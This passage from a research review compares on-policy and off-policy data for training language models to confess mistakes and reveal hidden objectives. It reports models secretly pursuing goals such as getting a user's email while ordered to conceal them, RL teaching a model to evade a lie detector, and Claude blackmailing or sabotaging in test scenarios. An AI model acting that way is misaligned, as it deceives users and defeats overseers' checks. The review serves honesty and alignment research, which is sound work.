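| None | About 5 points | 9% |
| The model's own mistakes | 5 points | 11% |
| Mistakes the model never gave | 48 points | 48% |

If half of the inserted answers were wrong, the standard error of the 43-point gap is at most about 14 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. It appeared only under the strongest pressure. All three models confessed reliably with no system prompt, and both trained models still did when the system prompt was merely an instruction to defend the answer.

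The off-policy advantage was larger on two of the original hidden-objective tasks, in which the model acts as a tutor while secretly trying to get the user's email address or promote a link. When the models were asked directly about their objectives, the off-policy model scored close to the maximum and the on-policy model scored far lower. Only the off-policy model reliably revealed its objective when asked open-ended questions. A third kind of dataset contained all ten of the model's answers to each question, right or wrong. Its multiple-choice version had nearly four times as many examples as the others but, like the on-policy data, transferred much less well than the off-policy data.

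Chaurasia and colleagues measured the loss of factual accuracy only for models trained on free-form answers. The original model from *Spilling the Beans* had a similar error rate, 43%, so the loss is not specific to the new dataset.

Developers could avoid this drawback by leaving the deployed model unchanged and using the fine-tuned copy only as an auditor. When Li and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer questions about transcripts written by the original model, its F1 score was still 0.90, although it became easier to mislead with a false cover story. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a related approach, putting the honest behavior in added weights that are switched off during normal use.

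### Two explanations that failed

The most natural explanation is that the model believes its own mistakes. If so, training it to call those answers false would teach it to contradict its beliefs rather than to be honest. Li and colleagues found support for this using very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training on reports that matched the truth but contradicted the model's belief produced almost no transfer to hidden objectives, while reports that matched the belief but contradicted the truth restored much of the transfer.

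Chaurasia and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing two sets of the model's own mistakes. The model gave the wrong answers in one set 13% of the time on average, and those in the other 65% of the time. The two sets gave nearly identical results on the hidden-objective tasks, both well below the results from off-policy data. If belief were the cause, the 13% set should have transferred better, because the model held those mistakes more weakly.

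The test was small and used only one evaluation. An average of 65% is also impossible for questions that the model gets right at least 40% of the time, so the test must have used harder questions than the main comparison or measured belief differently. The model had almost no belief in any of the off-policy answers, so the test can't separate the effect of an answer's source from the effect of that low belief. Ten attempts are also too few to show that an answer is never chosen, because an answer that the model gives 5% of the time would be absent from all ten with probability $0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$.

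The on-policy model rejected wrong answers from elsewhere as well as its own, which is evidence against the possibility that on-policy training only taught it to disown its own answers. Both trained models rejected 89% of wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gives. Of GPT-4.1's typical mistakes, the on-policy model rejected 47% and the off-policy model rejected 27%.

This test didn't include right answers, so the 47% may partly reflect a tendency to reject any familiar answer, even a correct one. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models correct errors presented by someone else but often miss the same errors in their own output.

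### Learning to lie before learning to confess

Li and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the source of the mistake matters less than whether the model learns to make it. When they kept the outside mistakes in the conversation but trained the model only on its honest reports, detection of hidden objectives fell sharply on two tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of them. Adding an instruction to give a false answer, which made the mistakes more like what the model would write, partly restored the transfer.

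Their explanation is that the original model was already honest in this setting, so the training had little to correct. The model reported accurately on its answers 99% of the time. After it was trained only to give false answers, it reported accurately 72% of the time. If it also assigns these probabilities to the accurate report, the SFT loss on that choice is $-\ln 0.99\approx 0.01$ before training on false answers and $-\ln 0.72\approx 0.33$ after, which leaves the honesty training much more to correct.

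The model's own mistakes don't have this effect, because the model already makes them. Suppose it answers a question correctly 60% of the time, gives one wrong answer 39% of the time and gives another 1% of the time. Training it to give the right answer and the common wrong one equally often shifts its answer distribution by only 0.03 nats, measured by KL(new‖old). Using the rare wrong answer instead shifts it by 1.86 nats. The smaller change preserves factual accuracy but may leave too little dishonesty to correct.

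This account fits the main result but is not proven. If it were right, training on a mistake the model makes 13% of the time should also teach more new lying than training on one it makes 65% of the time, but the two transferred equally well. Disobedience could also explain part of the difference, because the new tests again put the order to conceal in the system prompt, and Li and colleagues traced the weaker obedience to training on false answers. Chaurasia and colleagues did not measure whether the off-policy model was less obedient than the on-policy one.

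Their favored hypothesis is that the model learns to give reports consistent with the beliefs its behavior reveals, and that this habit transfers. They could not examine GPT-4.1's internal representations because the model is closed. Their results come from that one model, mostly with one random seed per dataset. Tan and Li both worked on the original method, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison.

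### The mistake was on-policy, but the confession was not

The on-policy and off-policy datasets differed in who wrote the mistake. In both, the researchers rather than the model supplied the confession, a short standard sentence such as "No, that was incorrect." The "on-policy" mistakes were collected before training began, so they were a fixed set of self-generated data.

In a fully on-policy version, the current model would answer the question and report on its answer, and a judge would score the report. OpenAI's work on confessions, as *Split Personality Training* describes it, comes closer to this by rewarding honest confessions separately from the main answer. The comparison by Chaurasia and colleagues counts against the general rule that a model's own text is better training material, but it doesn't test whether on-policy confessions generalize better than written ones.

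Here, the compounding-error argument supports only the narrow prediction that training a model on its own mistakes should improve its reports on those mistakes. A model reporting on its own answer starts from a state that includes that answer, and this training covers such states. The 47% and 27% rejection rates are consistent with the prediction.

The argument doesn't predict which dataset will transfer better to a hidden objective. Neither dataset contains long tutoring conversations with a secret goal, and the argument covers drift within a response, not a change of task. One word, "Yes" or "No", also usually decides the model's report, so errors have almost no chance to compound.

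### Other cases in which less on-policy data generalized further

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for harmful actions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 responses in which Claude resisted similar temptations without special instructions reduced the rate of such behavior only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when they sampled the responses with a system prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning, then removed the prompt before training.

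Training on conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement with 1/28 as much data, even though the model itself faced no temptation in them. Claude wrote each response with guidance from Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values Claude should have, then revised it to fit the constitution better. Without the revision step, the rate was 19%.

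The most useful text was therefore further from what the model would have written unprompted. It also contained more careful ethical reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that being off-policy itself helped. Claude wrote both the plain and the improved responses, which may have limited the harm an unfamiliar style can cause.

Training text doesn't have to consist of responses. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. In another study, Anthropic trained models on documents describing different values, then fine-tuned them on the same examples about cheese preferences. Each model generalized from those examples toward the values in its own documents.

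Two other results on honesty count against a general preference for on-policy data. Anthropic fine-tuned open models to say whether they had lied, using the models' own lies, but on new kinds of lies the fine-tuned models barely beat models that had only been prompted. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that on-policy reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade an imperfect lie detector, while DPO on stored responses led to much less deception.

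By contrast, *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) found that training models to flag misbehavior in their own recorded actions transferred well to new environments, perhaps because the models had acted deliberately rather than by mistake.

These results, like the mixed preference-training results of Sun and colleagues, suggest that the content of the data can outweigh its source.

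### Behavior too rare to sample

On-policy training can only reinforce or discourage what the model produces. On factual questions, GPT-4.1 makes honest errors but seldom lies, so its ordinary answers contain few lies it can be trained to confess. Similarly, if a model never refuses a request, its self-generated refusal data won't include that request.

If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent rollouts is

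$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, 1,000 rollouts give about a 10% chance of seeing it, and 10,000 give a 63% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 rollouts, and collecting 100 examples takes about a million on average. Yet a model that handles a billion similar requests a day would fail this way about 100,000 times daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain only hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

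Developers can look for such failures more efficiently by sampling from a different model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses deliberately unsafe versions of the model under test. If an unsafe version $q$ produces the failure half the time, 20 samples will contain about 10 examples. Developers can then estimate the original model's failure rate by weighting each example by $\pi(y\mid x)/q(y\mid x)$, the ratio of its probabilities under the original and unsafe models. The examples are off-policy, but they show failures that ordinary sampling would probably miss.

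Rare good behavior is just as hard to reinforce. If a model refuses a request once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight responses has less than a 0.1% chance of containing a refusal. GRPO gets no training signal from groups without one. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training stalls when the group size times the probability of success is far below 1 on most prompts. This often happens in mathematics. *POPE* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model found a correct solution to fewer than half the problems in one training set, even with 32 attempts at each.

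Better exploration can't fully remove this limit. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a simplified class of language models using the coverage coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_0$ the starting model. They proved that the number of samples any algorithm in their framework needs grows at least in proportion to this coefficient, up to a limit set by the KL penalty. If the best policy always gives a refusal that the starting model gives once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient is 10,000.

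An outside demonstration adds the missing refusal to the training data without waiting for the model to produce it. Similarly, the outside wrong answers in self-report fine-tuning supply lies that the model rarely tells. But *POPE* found that imitating outside solutions often limits later gains from reinforcement learning, and that using them directly as off-policy data in reinforcement learning makes training unstable.

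*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes a compromise for hard math problems, in which the model receives the beginning of a successful solution and writes the rest. A developer could likewise give a model that never refuses the opening of a refusal. The model would then practice completing refusals, but it might still need ordinary SFT to learn to begin them.
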